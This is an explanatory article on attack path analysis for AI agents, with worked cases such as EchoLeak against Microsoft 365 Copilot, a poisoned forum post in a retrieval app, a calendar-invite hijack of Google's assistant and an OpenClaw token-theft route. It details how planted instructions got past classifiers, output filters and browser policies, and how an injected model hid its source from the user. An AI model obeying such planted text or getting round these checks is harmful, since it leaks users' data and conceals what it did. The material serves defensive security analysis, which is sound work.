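# Attack path analysis for AI systems: entry points, escalation actions and blast radius

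## Background: how agents act and how security analysts model attacks

Security analysts use attack path analysis to describe an attack as a sequence of steps. The sequence starts with something the attacker controls and ends in harm, and each step makes the next one possible. Security researchers developed the method for company networks, where the steps run from one computer or user account to another. Since about 2023, developers have been connecting language models to mailboxes, files, web pages and program code, and an attack on such a system also tends to pass through several of its parts before causing harm.

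### The agent loop

Most of the systems in question are agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching files, sending mail or running code. The program works in a loop:

1. It assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one time: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever earlier steps have brought in.
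2. The model reads this text and writes more text. The new text can be a final answer, or it can be a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with (for a mail tool, say, an address and a message).
3. The program runs the tool.
4. The program adds the result to the context window, and the model reads again.

According to *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, the loop repeats until the agent has met the user's goal, used up its budget or refused to continue. The model itself only writes text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or mailbox. Dehghantanha therefore recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the program has to check before running it.

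Many agents also search a collection of documents. A retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the context window. A passage that resembles the query can therefore enter the context window without anyone opening or approving it.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of text, with no separate channel for data. In database software, by contrast, a programmer can send a command and a customer's name separately, so that the database treats the name as data even when it looks like a command. Developers mark which passages come from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to treat passages according to these marks, but this is a learned tendency that an attacker's text can sometimes override.

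Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it, as when a user of a customer-service chatbot writes a message meant to override the operator's rules. It is indirect if it is in content the model reads for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. An attacker who plants an indirect injection needs no account on the system and may never interact with it. The victim is the user, who has usually asked for something ordinary.

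Dehghantanha gives a hypothetical case. A coding assistant can browse the web and use a shell, which lets it run typed commands on an operating system. Its user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks a project and copies it, including the README, the file of notes that comes with most software. An attacker has added a line to the README instructing the AI to download and run a program from the attacker's server. That line enters the context window next to the genuine setup notes. Because the model is looking for setup instructions to follow, it may well include the line in its plan. If it does, the shell tool runs the attacker's program.

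The case is hypothetical, but the survey also cites research in which indirect injections compromised real agents from end to end. Developers can clean incoming text, separate the roles more strictly and mark retrieved passages with delimiters. These measures help, but Dehghantanha judges from the evidence from 2023 to 2025 that none of them is reliable yet. Designers should therefore assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This assumption is pessimistic, since models don't follow every injection, but it is convenient for an analyst of attack paths, who can then focus on what the attacker gains once the model follows one.

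### Privilege and least privilege

The answer depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do, which security analysts describe with a few standard terms. A *threat model* describes who might attack a system, what those attackers can do, and what they would want to steal, change or stop. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in one component that lets someone break that component's security rules. A *privilege* is a right to do something on a system, such as read a folder or install software. *Least privilege* is the rule that every person and program should have only the privileges their task requires.

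An agent's tools run with the privileges the developer gave them, no matter who wrote the text that led to the call. If the coding assistant's shell had run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no access to the internet or the user's files, the line in the README could still have misled the model, but the attacker would have gained very little.

### Attack trees

The practice of drawing attacks as connected steps is much older than language models. Edward Amoroso described "threat trees" in a textbook of 1994, and the version that became widely known is the one that Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, set out for programmers. Schneier wanted to know in what different ways somebody could reach a given goal, and which of those ways a particular attacker would choose. The goal stands at the top of the tree and the ways of reaching it branch out below. His main example is a physical safe,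 and one corner of that tree looks like this:

```
Get the combination from the owner      [OR: one branch is enough]
├── Bribe the owner
└── Eavesdrop                           [AND: both are necessary]
    ├── Listen to a conversation
    └── Get the owner to say the combination
```

An analyst then assigns values to the lowest entries and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any of its branches is possible, and an AND node is possible only when all of its branches are. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches' costs.

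The arithmetic is simple, but it can correct intuitions about a defence. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the defender gives the person who knows the combination a raise, the price of a bribe rises to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because another branch is now the cheapest, which Schneier supposes is hiring thugs to make threats. He found something similar with PGP, an email encryption program. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but an attacker could record what they typed much more easily than break a key.

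Schneier concedes that an analyst building an attack tree may fail to think of an attack. He suggests giving the tree to someone else and repeating the process, possibly over several months.

### Attack graphs

Trees also represent some attacks poorly because they have no loops. In these attacks, intruders move from one machine in a network to another, return to the first with more rights, and set off in a new direction. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Swiler and Phillips (1998) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States raised this objection to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how single failures lead to an accident. They proposed using a graph instead.

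They wanted to know how an adversary could use known weaknesses to do damage, and what an adversary who got in through one particular weakness could do from there. The scanning tools of the day showed neither. A program named SATAN, for example, checked each machine for a "laundry list" of conditions, such as an insecure version of the mail software. An administrator could patch the items on the list, but could not learn from it how they might combine or which to fix first.

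In Swiler and Phillips's graph, each node is a stage of an attack, defined by which machines the attacker has reached, with what level of access (guest, normal user, administrator and so on), and what the attacker has changed so far. Each edge is a single action that leads from one stage to another. In their small example, the attacker wants user-level access to machine M but can physically reach only machine B. The attacker starts B from a CD to become its administrator, takes on the identity of a user who has accounts on both machines, and logs in to M without having to break anything on it, because M accepts that user's remote logins.

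Two features of this design apply fairly well to agents. First, Swiler and Phillips allowed the action on an edge to be taken by an "unwitting assistant" as well as by the attacker. Their assistant could be an employee who runs a disguised malicious program, and an agent that obeys a planted instruction also fits the description. Second, a path through the graph counts as an attack if each of its steps is feasible, even if nobody has ever carried it out, so the analyst can find new combinations of familiar steps.

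At first, analysts drew such graphs by hand. Jha, Sheyner and Wing report in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that red teams, the specialists who attack a system to test it, often covered floor-to-ceiling whiteboards with them, and that drawing them by hand became impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. They instead generated the graphs with software, aiming to find every path that ends in the intruder's success and the smallest set of defensive measures that would block them all.

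### The intrusion kill chain

Both trees and graphs describe what an attacker could do to a system. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, started instead from what particular attackers had already done. They focused on well-funded groups that return to the same target for years. They argued that the usual response to an incident wrongly assumed that defenders act after the break-in and that the break-in came from a flaw they can fix. They asked at which points in an intrusion a defender could have noticed or stopped it, and what defenders could learn from one attempt that would help against the next.

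Their model, the intrusion kill chain, has seven phases:

- reconnaissance, in which the attacker chooses and researches a target;
- weaponization, in which the attacker packs remote-access software together with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability);
- delivery, for example as an email attachment;
- exploitation, when the attacker's code runs;
- installation of a backdoor, which preserves access;
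- command and control, when the infected machine contacts the attacker's server and the attacker can steer it;
- actions on objectives, most often copying data out.

The attacker has to get through every phase, so a single effective defence anywhere stops the intrusion. An attacker who reuses any part of an earlier operation therefore gives the defenders another chance to stop it. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and find a previously unseen exploit in what they caught. In March the group changes its packaging and delivery and gets past the defences in those phases, but it reuses the exploit, and the defenders are now ready for it. By June the defenders have defences in place from weaponization to command and control.

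One defence is enough to stop a single chain, but an attacker with several routes may just switch to another when one is blocked, as with the bribe and the safe. Critics have also pointed out that the model fits insiders badly, since they already have access, and that defenders cannot see the early phases. The README attack fits only partly. It has a delivery phase of sorts, but it could do its damage without installing a backdoor or contacting a server, for example if a planted line told the agent to delete files. Several authors have since proposed kill chains made for AI.

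### Attack paths through identities

The work closest to the problem of agents is about attacks that need hardly any vulnerabilities. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied what they called the identity snowball attack. When Alice logs in to her desktop computer, it receives a digital ticket that lets it act on her behalf, so she doesn't have to type her password for every service. An attacker who takes over the desktop can use the ticket too. If Alice is an administrator on a laptop and a test machine, the attacker can take over both, wait for other people to log in there, and use their tickets to take over more machines, all while the login system works as designed.

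Dunagan, a Microsoft researcher, and his colleagues wanted to know how far an attacker could get from one compromised machine using rights people already held, and which of those rights an organisation could remove without stopping anyone's work. The nodes in their graph are machines, accounts and security groups, and an edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. Taking Alice out of the group that administers the test machine removes one edge, and with it the route to that machine.

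In the one organisation that Dunagan and colleagues analysed, with several hundred thousand users and machines, an attacker could start from almost any computer and go on to compromise many others. The changes that their software proposed cut the number of machines able to start a large-scale snowball by 96%. Both findings come from the organisation's configuration data, so they describe what an attacker could have reached, not what attackers did. At the time, the researchers knew of no such attack inside a large company. The excess rights arose when people changed jobs and kept their old privileges, or when an administrator opened a demonstration machine to a large group because the presenter was still undecided, and then forgot about it. The researchers note that each decision could be reasonable locally even though the combination was dangerous, which explains much of why organisations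 that accept least privilege in principle still fail to achieve it.

The idea reached a wider audience through Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* (2015), a short post by John Lambert. It traces an attacker's path from a server that hundreds of people use, through the accounts of two of them, to the workstations those two administer, and from there to other accounts with control over the company's most valuable machine. The security of that machine therefore depends on everything along the path. In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins recounts how he and two colleagues released BloodHound a year later. This free program maps such paths in real networks, and he says it finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks. Companies now sell continuous analysis of this kind as attack path management. SpecterOps (2025), one of the vendors, says the primary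 focus is almost always restricting access to the most highly privileged identities.

An agent belongs on such a map because it acts with rights that a user or company has lent to it. An intruder in a network first has to take over a machine or an account, whereas the author of a web page may gain the use of an agent's rights when the agent reads the page. Dehghantanha therefore draws attacks on agents as graphs. In one path, a web page the attacker controls leads the model to write a malicious tool command, which alters a system file. For a particular AI system, the analyst then has to find which sequences lead from something an outsider controls to serious harm.

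## What an attack path is

An attack path is a sequence of steps from a starting state to a harmful final state. To find attack paths, an analyst needs an exact rule for which sequences count, based on what each step requires and what it changes.

A state is a list of facts about the system and the attacker at one moment, such as "the attacker can send email to Alice" or "Alice's assistant can read her mailbox". A step has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts that hold afterwards. Before starting, the analyst also writes down a list H of outcomes that count as harm. If S(0) is the starting state, a sequence of n steps is an attack path when, for every step i:

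```
pre(i) ⊆ S(i−1)            the preconditions already hold
S(i) = S(i−1) ∪ eff(i)     the effects join the list of facts
S(n) contains an outcome from H
```

The second line is a simplification that holds only if the attacker never loses anything. If a password changes halfway through, the analyst has to remove the old fact from the list. A step isn't part of the path if the attack still works without it.

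The attacker does not have to take every step. In the README case, the coding assistant takes every step after the first. Internet access from the assistant's shell is a precondition for the download.

### The record of a path

For each path, the analyst fills in a record with these fields:

- the attacker: who they are, what they control at the start and what they cannot do;
- the entry point, which is the channel that brings their content or request into the system, such as an email;
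- the steps in order, with the trust boundary that each one uses (a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different rights or different degrees of trust);
- the escalation action, after which the attacker can cause something that was out of reach before;
- the exit channel through which data leave, or the final effect if nothing has to leave;
- the blast radius, which is everything that could be read, changed or stopped once a given component is under the attacker's influence;
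- the evidence for each step.

The exit channel is optional because some attacks do their damage inside the system. According to Microsoft (2025), the results of indirect prompt injection can range from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar but longer record to review 98 sources on attacks against agents. It records where malicious content enters separately from the condition that activates it, because entry and activation can be far apart in time. Of the 34 attacks in the collection that poison an agent's memory or documents, 31 take effect only when the agent later retrieves or recalls the poisoned text. An analyst using the definition above would record that retrieval as a step with its own preconditions.

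Filling in such records takes judgement. Two people coded the sources for Truong-Le and colleagues. Before comparing notes, they had listed 367 distinct attacks between them, but only 164 were on both lists. Some of the mismatch came from attacks that one coder missed, and some arose because the coders disagreed about where one attack ends and another begins.

### EchoLeak: what the attacker starts with

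Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history, and adds what it finds to a language model's context window. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of a security company, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee one email. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak, and the public register of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

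The main source is the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The later paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public documents, without rerunning it, and describes the starting state more explicitly. The attacker can email an employee from any address, but has no account in the organisation and cannot query Copilot. The employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. The email is plain text with no malware attached, so the company's spam filter lets it through.

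The attacker must get past four protections. A classifier looks for prompt injections in incoming content. An output filter removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. A content security policy restricts the employee's browser to loading images from a list of approved web domains. Copilot also cites its sources, which could reveal the email.

### EchoLeak: the steps

Ravia's team wrote the email as if its instructions were for the employee. It never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through.

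The email then had to get into the context window, which happens only if the employee asks about something similar to the email's content. The team therefore made it very long, with headings such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each one. They expected the retriever to split the email into passages, so that questions on many subjects would match one of them. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate.

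The instructions were to take the most sensitive information in the context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. A single request to that address would deliver the data, because anyone who runs a web server can see which addresses visitors request. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the team had to find something else to make the request.

They first had Copilot offer the address as a link. The output filter removed outside links written in the usual form, with the address right after the link text. But Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, also allows the address on a separate line, and the filter missed that form. The attack now worked if the employee clicked the link.

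The team replaced the link with an image, which browsers load automatically, so no click was needed. The content security policy then blocked the request because the attacker's server was not on its list of approved domains. The team searched those domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service belonging to Microsoft Teams needed no invitation. The browser requests the image from Teams, which requests it from the attacker's server at an address that contains the stolen data.

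| Step | What acts | Trust boundary | Flaw or permitted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | Attacker | Internet to company mailbox | Permitted: employees get mail from strangers |
| 2. The email passes as harmless | Classifier | Outside text to material for the model | Flaw: the classifier misses the injection |
| 3. A work question brings in a passage | Employee and retriever | Mailbox to context window | Permitted: Copilot is meant to search mail |
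| 4. The model writes internal data into an image address | Model | Outsider's text to internal data | Flaw: prompt injection |
| 5. The address stays in the answer | Output filter | Model's output to chat page | Flaw: the filter misses one way of writing it |
| 6. The browser requests the image | Browser | Chat page to Teams | Permitted: Teams is on the approved list |
| 7. Teams requests the attacker's address | Teams service | Microsoft's service to internet | Permitted separately, unsafe in combination |

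The email also told its "recipient" never to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its sources. The data would leak without this instruction, so hiding the source is not a step on the path, but it is worth recording because it makes the theft harder to notice. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would see what looked like a broken image or link.

### EchoLeak: the rest of the record

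Step 4 is the escalation action because the attacker, who until then could only put text in front of Copilot, can now use that text to determine what happens to internal data. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with more rights than the person who started it. He calls this step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The exit channel is the image request that Teams passes on.

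The blast radius is harder to determine. Ravia says the attack could leak anything in the model's context: the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the conversation, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, says it might expose everything Copilot has access to. Both can be right if Ravia means a single question and Cybersecurity Dive means many questions over several weeks. An email that could make Copilot run new searches would expose the wider set of data at once, but Ravia's account doesn't show this. No step in the attack changed or deleted data, although Ravia's conclusion mentions compromised "data integrity".

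The number of flaws the attack needed depends partly on the analyst. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main chain: the prompt injection, the gap in the output filter and the content security policy bypass. The third is debatable because the browser applied the policy correctly and Teams worked as designed. The mistake was to approve a domain that would forward a request to any server. Reddy and Gujral classify the bypass as server-side request forgery, the usual term for tricking a server into making a request on an attacker's behalf.

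Schneider (not Schneier, who popularised attack trees) reviews the security of agent systems in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026). He writes that attacks like EchoLeak don't break individual components and that every step works as designed. This is true of steps 1, 3 and 6, but the classifier and the output filter both failed to do what they were designed to do. EchoLeak is therefore a mixed path, and an analyst who looked only for flaws or only for misused features would have missed part of it.

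Even official severity scores depend on where the scorer sees a boundary. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Most of the gap arises because only Microsoft's score counts the harm as reaching beyond the flawed component into something under separate protection. Naming the boundary at each step of an attack path at least lets readers see the source of such a disagreement.

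### EchoLeak: what was demonstrated

Aim Labs built a working attack against the actual product. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system, but the theft took place in a researchers' demonstration. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, where planted instructions make a model put private data into a link. EchoLeak differed mainly in that nobody had to click and that it worked despite several protections.

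A "zero-click" attack can still require the employee to do something. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot scans emails in the background, which would make the employee's question unnecessary. In Ravia's more technical account, Copilot retrieves the email in response to a question. The question therefore stays in the record as a precondition, though almost any Copilot user would eventually meet it.

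Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found further problems in May and completed the fix that month. It published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim disclosed the flaw publicly. A copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no action needed from users. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and thanked Aim for reporting the problem "before our customers were impacted".

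The evidence for this comes largely from Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to search its logs. Nobody has published evidence against it. Adir Gruss, Aim's technical chief, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them. The evidence field should therefore record that researchers demonstrated the attack path on the real product, that the vendor closed it in May 2025, and that there is no known use by attackers.

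### Vectors, data flows, trees and graphs

Security analysts have several neighbouring terms that people tend to mix up with attack paths.

An attack vector is the means by which an attack reaches its target. Ravia uses the term for the email that gets past the classifier. In the official record, the attack vector field contains only the word "network". In both senses, the vector excludes everything that happens after the attack arrives. The link and image versions of EchoLeak have the same vector, although only the link version needs a click.

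A data flow is any movement of data between components, harmful or not. For example, emails flow into Copilot's context window in normal use. A data flow diagram is a good place to look for attack paths, but it doesn't include an attacker or a harmful outcome, and it usually doesn't show the conditions each flow requires.

An attack tree shows many ways to reach one goal. If the goal is to steal an employee's data through Copilot, EchoLeak is one branch. Another is SearchLeak, a flaw that starts from a crafted link instead of an email, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). To get a path from a tree, the analyst chooses one branch at every OR, keeps all the branches at every AND, and puts the steps in order, which the tree doesn't specify. Schneider instead finds paths first, by walking through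 scenarios, and then draws trees of the most dangerous ones to see which controls could block them.

An attack graph contains all the modelled steps and their preconditions, for every starting point and every goal, and each attack path is one route through it. The three versions of EchoLeak would be routes that start the same way and then diverge, because one requires a click, one requires an accepted SharePoint invitation and one requires neither. The graph omits any step that nobody has modelled, so a graph of Copilot drawn in 2024 would have contained the Teams route only if somebody had entered that a Teams service fetches outside addresses.

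### A one-step attack on a chatbot

Suppose a user sends a shop's chatbot one cleverly written message that gets it to state that the shop was founded on the moon. This attack has one step, which the definition allows, since n can be 1. But it may not reach the harmful final state that the definition requires, because only the user who asked for the false statement sees it.

In its severity classification for flaws in AI systems, Microsoft (2023) usually treats a case as out of scope when the impact is limited to the attacker, for example when only the attacker sees a manipulated response. Truong-Le and colleagues similarly left out attacks that only produce an undesirable text response.

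The analyst should still record the attempt, because it shows that a user's message can override the operator's instructions. The entry point is the chat box, and the trust boundary lies between the user's text and the operator's. The final effect is a false sentence on the attacker's own screen. The fields for exit channel and blast radius stay empty, and the record is a finding about the model but not yet an attack path.

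It becomes a path if something else depends on the chatbot's answer. If the shop displays answers to other customers, or if a refund program acts on them, there is a second step and somebody else to harm. A shop that fears embarrassing screenshots may also add "the chatbot says something absurd in public" to H, its list of harms, and the user can then complete that path by posting a screenshot. This is a legitimate choice, but the shop should make it before the analysis starts. Otherwise, any odd answer could be labeled an attack after the fact.

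### A path with an undemonstrated step

Ravia's account gives a good example of the opposite problem. Before settling on the email with many headings, the team had a more elegant idea for getting an email retrieved. They would repeat the same instructions many times and change each copy slightly, with random characters or with letters swapped for similar-looking symbols. Every copy should still be readable to the model, but the retriever might compute very different numbers for them, so that together they would match questions on almost any subject.

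The team tested part of this on text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. The similarity between a text and its disturbed copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than that between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But Microsoft had not published how Copilot's retriever works, so the team could not tell which copies would cover the space well and used the headings instead.

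In a version of EchoLeak with disturbed copies, therefore, every step but one has worked on the real product. By Swiler and Phillips's standard, this path belongs in the analysis if the remaining step is feasible, but an analyst should not present it as an attack that works. Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish attacks seen in the wild, attacks demonstrated in a sandbox, and attacks described only in theory. An analyst can apply the same labels to single steps and give the whole path the label of the step with the weakest evidence.

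Here the record should mark the retrieval step as theoretical for Copilot and cite the test on the other model as partial support. It should also list what still needs testing, which is whether Copilot retrieves disturbed copies for unrelated questions and whether its model still follows them. Finally, it should note that the plain headings achieve the same effect, so the danger of EchoLeak never depended on the unproven step. When an unproven step has no such substitute, the whole claim of harm depends on it, and the analyst should test it first.

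An attack path needs an end-to-end test even if every step has worked separately. Someone may have demonstrated one step on last year's version of a product and another under settings that no customer uses, in which case the product was never in a state that met the preconditions for both steps.

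## Stage models of attacks on AI systems

A stage model lists the kinds of step an analyst needs to look for when recording an attack path, usually in the order attackers tend to take them. The best-known example is the intrusion kill chain, and several groups have written versions for AI systems since 2025.

A stage is more general than a step. Persistence, for instance, is a stage that covers anything that lets an attacker's influence outlast one conversation. One step within it would be "the assistant saves the attacker's sentence to its memory, which it can do without asking the user". An analyst can check whether the assistant in a particular product can save to memory without asking, so a path that includes this step can turn out to be wrong about that product. A stage model doesn't describe any particular product, so it should be judged by whether it helps analysts find real paths.

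### A document-retrieval system, stage by stage

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, which the chip maker published in September 2025, has five stages:

- recon, in which the attacker finds out how data reach the model, which tools the application has and where its safeguards are;
- poison, in which the attacker puts malicious input where the model will read it;
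- hijack, when the model reads the input and its output begins to serve the attacker;
- persist, when the input stays in the session history, a memory or a shared database and can work again;
- impact, when the model's output triggers something outside the model, such as a payment or a leak.

The iterate/pivot loop applies mainly to agents that plan their own actions. After a first hijack, the attacker can poison more data sources, replace the agent's goals, or make the agent fetch new instructions each time the loop repeats.

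NVIDIA illustrates the stages with a simple application that uses a database of documents to answer questions. The attacker reads the documentation and learns that the database holds valuable internal information behind access controls. By testing the application, the attacker also finds that it collects comments from a public developer forum and doesn't filter out characters that a model can read but people can't see.

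The attacker writes a forum post with instructions hidden in such characters, and the application copies the post into its database. When another user asks about the post's topic, the retriever puts the post into the context window along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and encodes the documents in a web address. As in EchoLeak, the data leave when the user's browser requests that address. Persistence takes no extra effort, because the post can affect later questions for as long as it stays in the database. The attack does not involve the loop, because this application follows a fixed sequence.

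NVIDIA suggests ways to interrupt this attack at each stage after recon. The developers could filter out invisible characters before storing forum posts. They could process forum posts and internal documents in separate model calls, so that a hijacked model has nothing valuable to send. Logging the sources behind each answer would help staff find the bad post, and a content security policy could block the browser's request.

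Copilot had a policy of that last kind, but EchoLeak bypassed it. An analyst using the stage model would correctly look for a control at the point of impact, but can only find out whether the control works by tracing the attack path through the actual product.

### Reconnaissance after entry

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer model. It argues that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that hides how much the newer attacks do after the injection. The paper uses "promptware" for text, images or audio that make a model-based application behave like malware. The term excludes ordinary software exploits, even if the software contains a language model.

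The model has seven stages:

1. Initial access ends when the attacker's input is in the context window.
2. Privilege escalation, by which they mean jailbreaking, gets the model to do something that its training or the operator's instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance uses the model to find out which files, tools and data are within reach.
4. Persistence keeps the malicious input available for later sessions.
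5. Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions.
6. Lateral movement carries the attack to other agents, users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective cause the harm.

Brodt and colleagues place reconnaissance after entry, when the AI model carries it out on instructions in the planted text, whereas in the intrusion kill chain the attacker does it as the first step. An attacker who plants text on a web page may not know which assistant will read it, so the text can include instructions to examine the assistant's environment and choose the next action accordingly. Brodt and colleagues treat this stage as optional because an attacker who already knows the product can decide everything in advance.

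They also distinguish two kinds of persistence. An email in a mailbox takes effect only if a later question retrieves it, whereas an entry in an assistant's long-term memory enters every later conversation. Command and control requires some form of persistence and an application that fetches untrusted content from the internet.

Brodt and colleagues show how they assign stages with two cases in their appendix. In the first, the attacker sends the victim a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asks Google's assistant about upcoming events, the instructions give the assistant a new role and tell it to open a Zoom link once the victim says something like "thank you". Zoom then streams the victim's video. Brodt and colleagues count five stages: the invitation is initial access, the new role is privilege escalation, the invitation staying in the calendar is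 persistence, the move from the assistant to Zoom is lateral movement, and the streaming is the action on objective.

In the second case, a web page gets ChatGPT to save a memory that makes it fetch commands from a GitHub page. This attack also goes through five stages, but it includes command and control instead of the calendar attack's lateral movement.

### A stage for the model's context

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It connects a language model to the command line, files, a browser and about fifteen messaging platforms. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, security researchers filed 470 advisories, or notices of flaws, against it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by the part of the system affected and proposes a six-stage kill chain. The paper first appeared in March, and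 the count of 470 comes from its April revision.

The stages are initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five of them come from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The new one is context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that it makes the tool calls the attacker wants. A program that later checks these calls may not flag them, because each looks like one the user could have wanted.

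Suwansathit and colleagues then draw a grid of ten parts of the system against the six stages and mark where an attacker could exploit what. The container that isolates the agent's commands has marks under privilege escalation and impact, for example, and communication between agents has marks under all six stages. The grid doesn't show which marks connect, so the researchers describe one route separately:

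1. A tool call can tell OpenClaw to connect to a gateway, its central control program, at any address, including the attacker's server.
2. OpenClaw sends its access token when it connects, so the attacker obtains the token.
3. With the token, the attacker logs in to the real gateway and adds programs to the list of approved commands. The agent's next command can then run the attacker's program with full rights on the user's computer.

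The paper derives this route from the code changes that fixed the flaws and reports no end-to-end test. Its model places the route in execution, credential access and privilege escalation, while its abstract places it in delivery, exploitation, and command and control, which are phases of the intrusion kill chain. Both descriptions are defensible, but neither identifies what a developer should fix.

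Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, the main place where context manipulation happens. This is weak evidence that the new stage is unimportant, because advisories record flaws that developers can fix, and a model's tendency to follow planted text isn't a flaw in OpenClaw's code.

### ATLAS as a catalogue

MITRE, the American non-profit behind ATT&CK, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is the attacker's goal in a step, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An attack may use any combination of tactics and techniques.

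MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics in its July 2026 release. Two of them are Reconnaissance, which is gathering information to plan an attack, and Discovery, which is exploring the system from inside. NVIDIA's recon stage corresponds to Reconnaissance, while the reconnaissance stage of the promptware kill chain corresponds to Discovery. Reconnaissance comes at different points in the two models because the word refers to different activities in each, and one attack can include both.

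Every technique also has a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These labels help with the evidence field of a path record, but they describe techniques in general, so a path made up entirely of realized techniques may still be impossible in the system under study.

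The same release notes, from October 2025, list a technique called AI Agent Context Poisoning. ATT&CK's sister catalogue therefore already included context manipulation, as a technique rather than a stage, when Suwansathit and colleagues wrote that it had no equivalent in ATT&CK. Their claim may have been true of ATT&CK itself at the time. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) mentions AI-focused techniques among ATT&CK's October 2026 additions.

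An analyst should note which release of ATLAS an assessment uses. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that one project with industry partners helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Lateral Movement has been a tactic in ATLAS only since October 2025.

Analysts can also use a catalogue to map attack paths. When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw in February, its researchers matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the order in which the attackers used them. From the diagram, they could identify chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on.

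### The models side by side

The matches between stages in the table are approximate. A dash means a model has no separate stage for the activity, although the activity may appear under another heading.

| What happens | AI Kill Chain (NVIDIA) | Promptware kill chain | OpenClaw analysis | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the target from outside | Recon | – | – | Reconnaissance |
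| The attacker's text enters the system | Poison | Initial access | Initial access | Initial Access |
| The model follows the text | Hijack | Initial access, often with privilege escalation | Context manipulation | – |
| The planted text explores from inside | – | Reconnaissance | – | Discovery |
| The agent makes tool calls for the attacker | Hijack | Actions on objective | Execution | Execution |
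| The attacker steals passwords or tokens | – | – | Credential access | Credential Access |
| The attacker gains more rights on the system | – | – | Privilege escalation | Privilege Escalation |
| The influence outlasts the session | Persist | Persistence | – | Persistence |
| The attacker sends new instructions | Iterate/pivot | Command and control | – | Command and Control |
| The attack spreads | Iterate/pivot | Lateral movement | – | Lateral Movement |
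| The harm occurs | Impact | Actions on objective | Impact | Exfiltration or Impact |

The table leaves out five ATLAS tactics, including Defense Evasion and Resource Development, that have no stage of their own in the other models.

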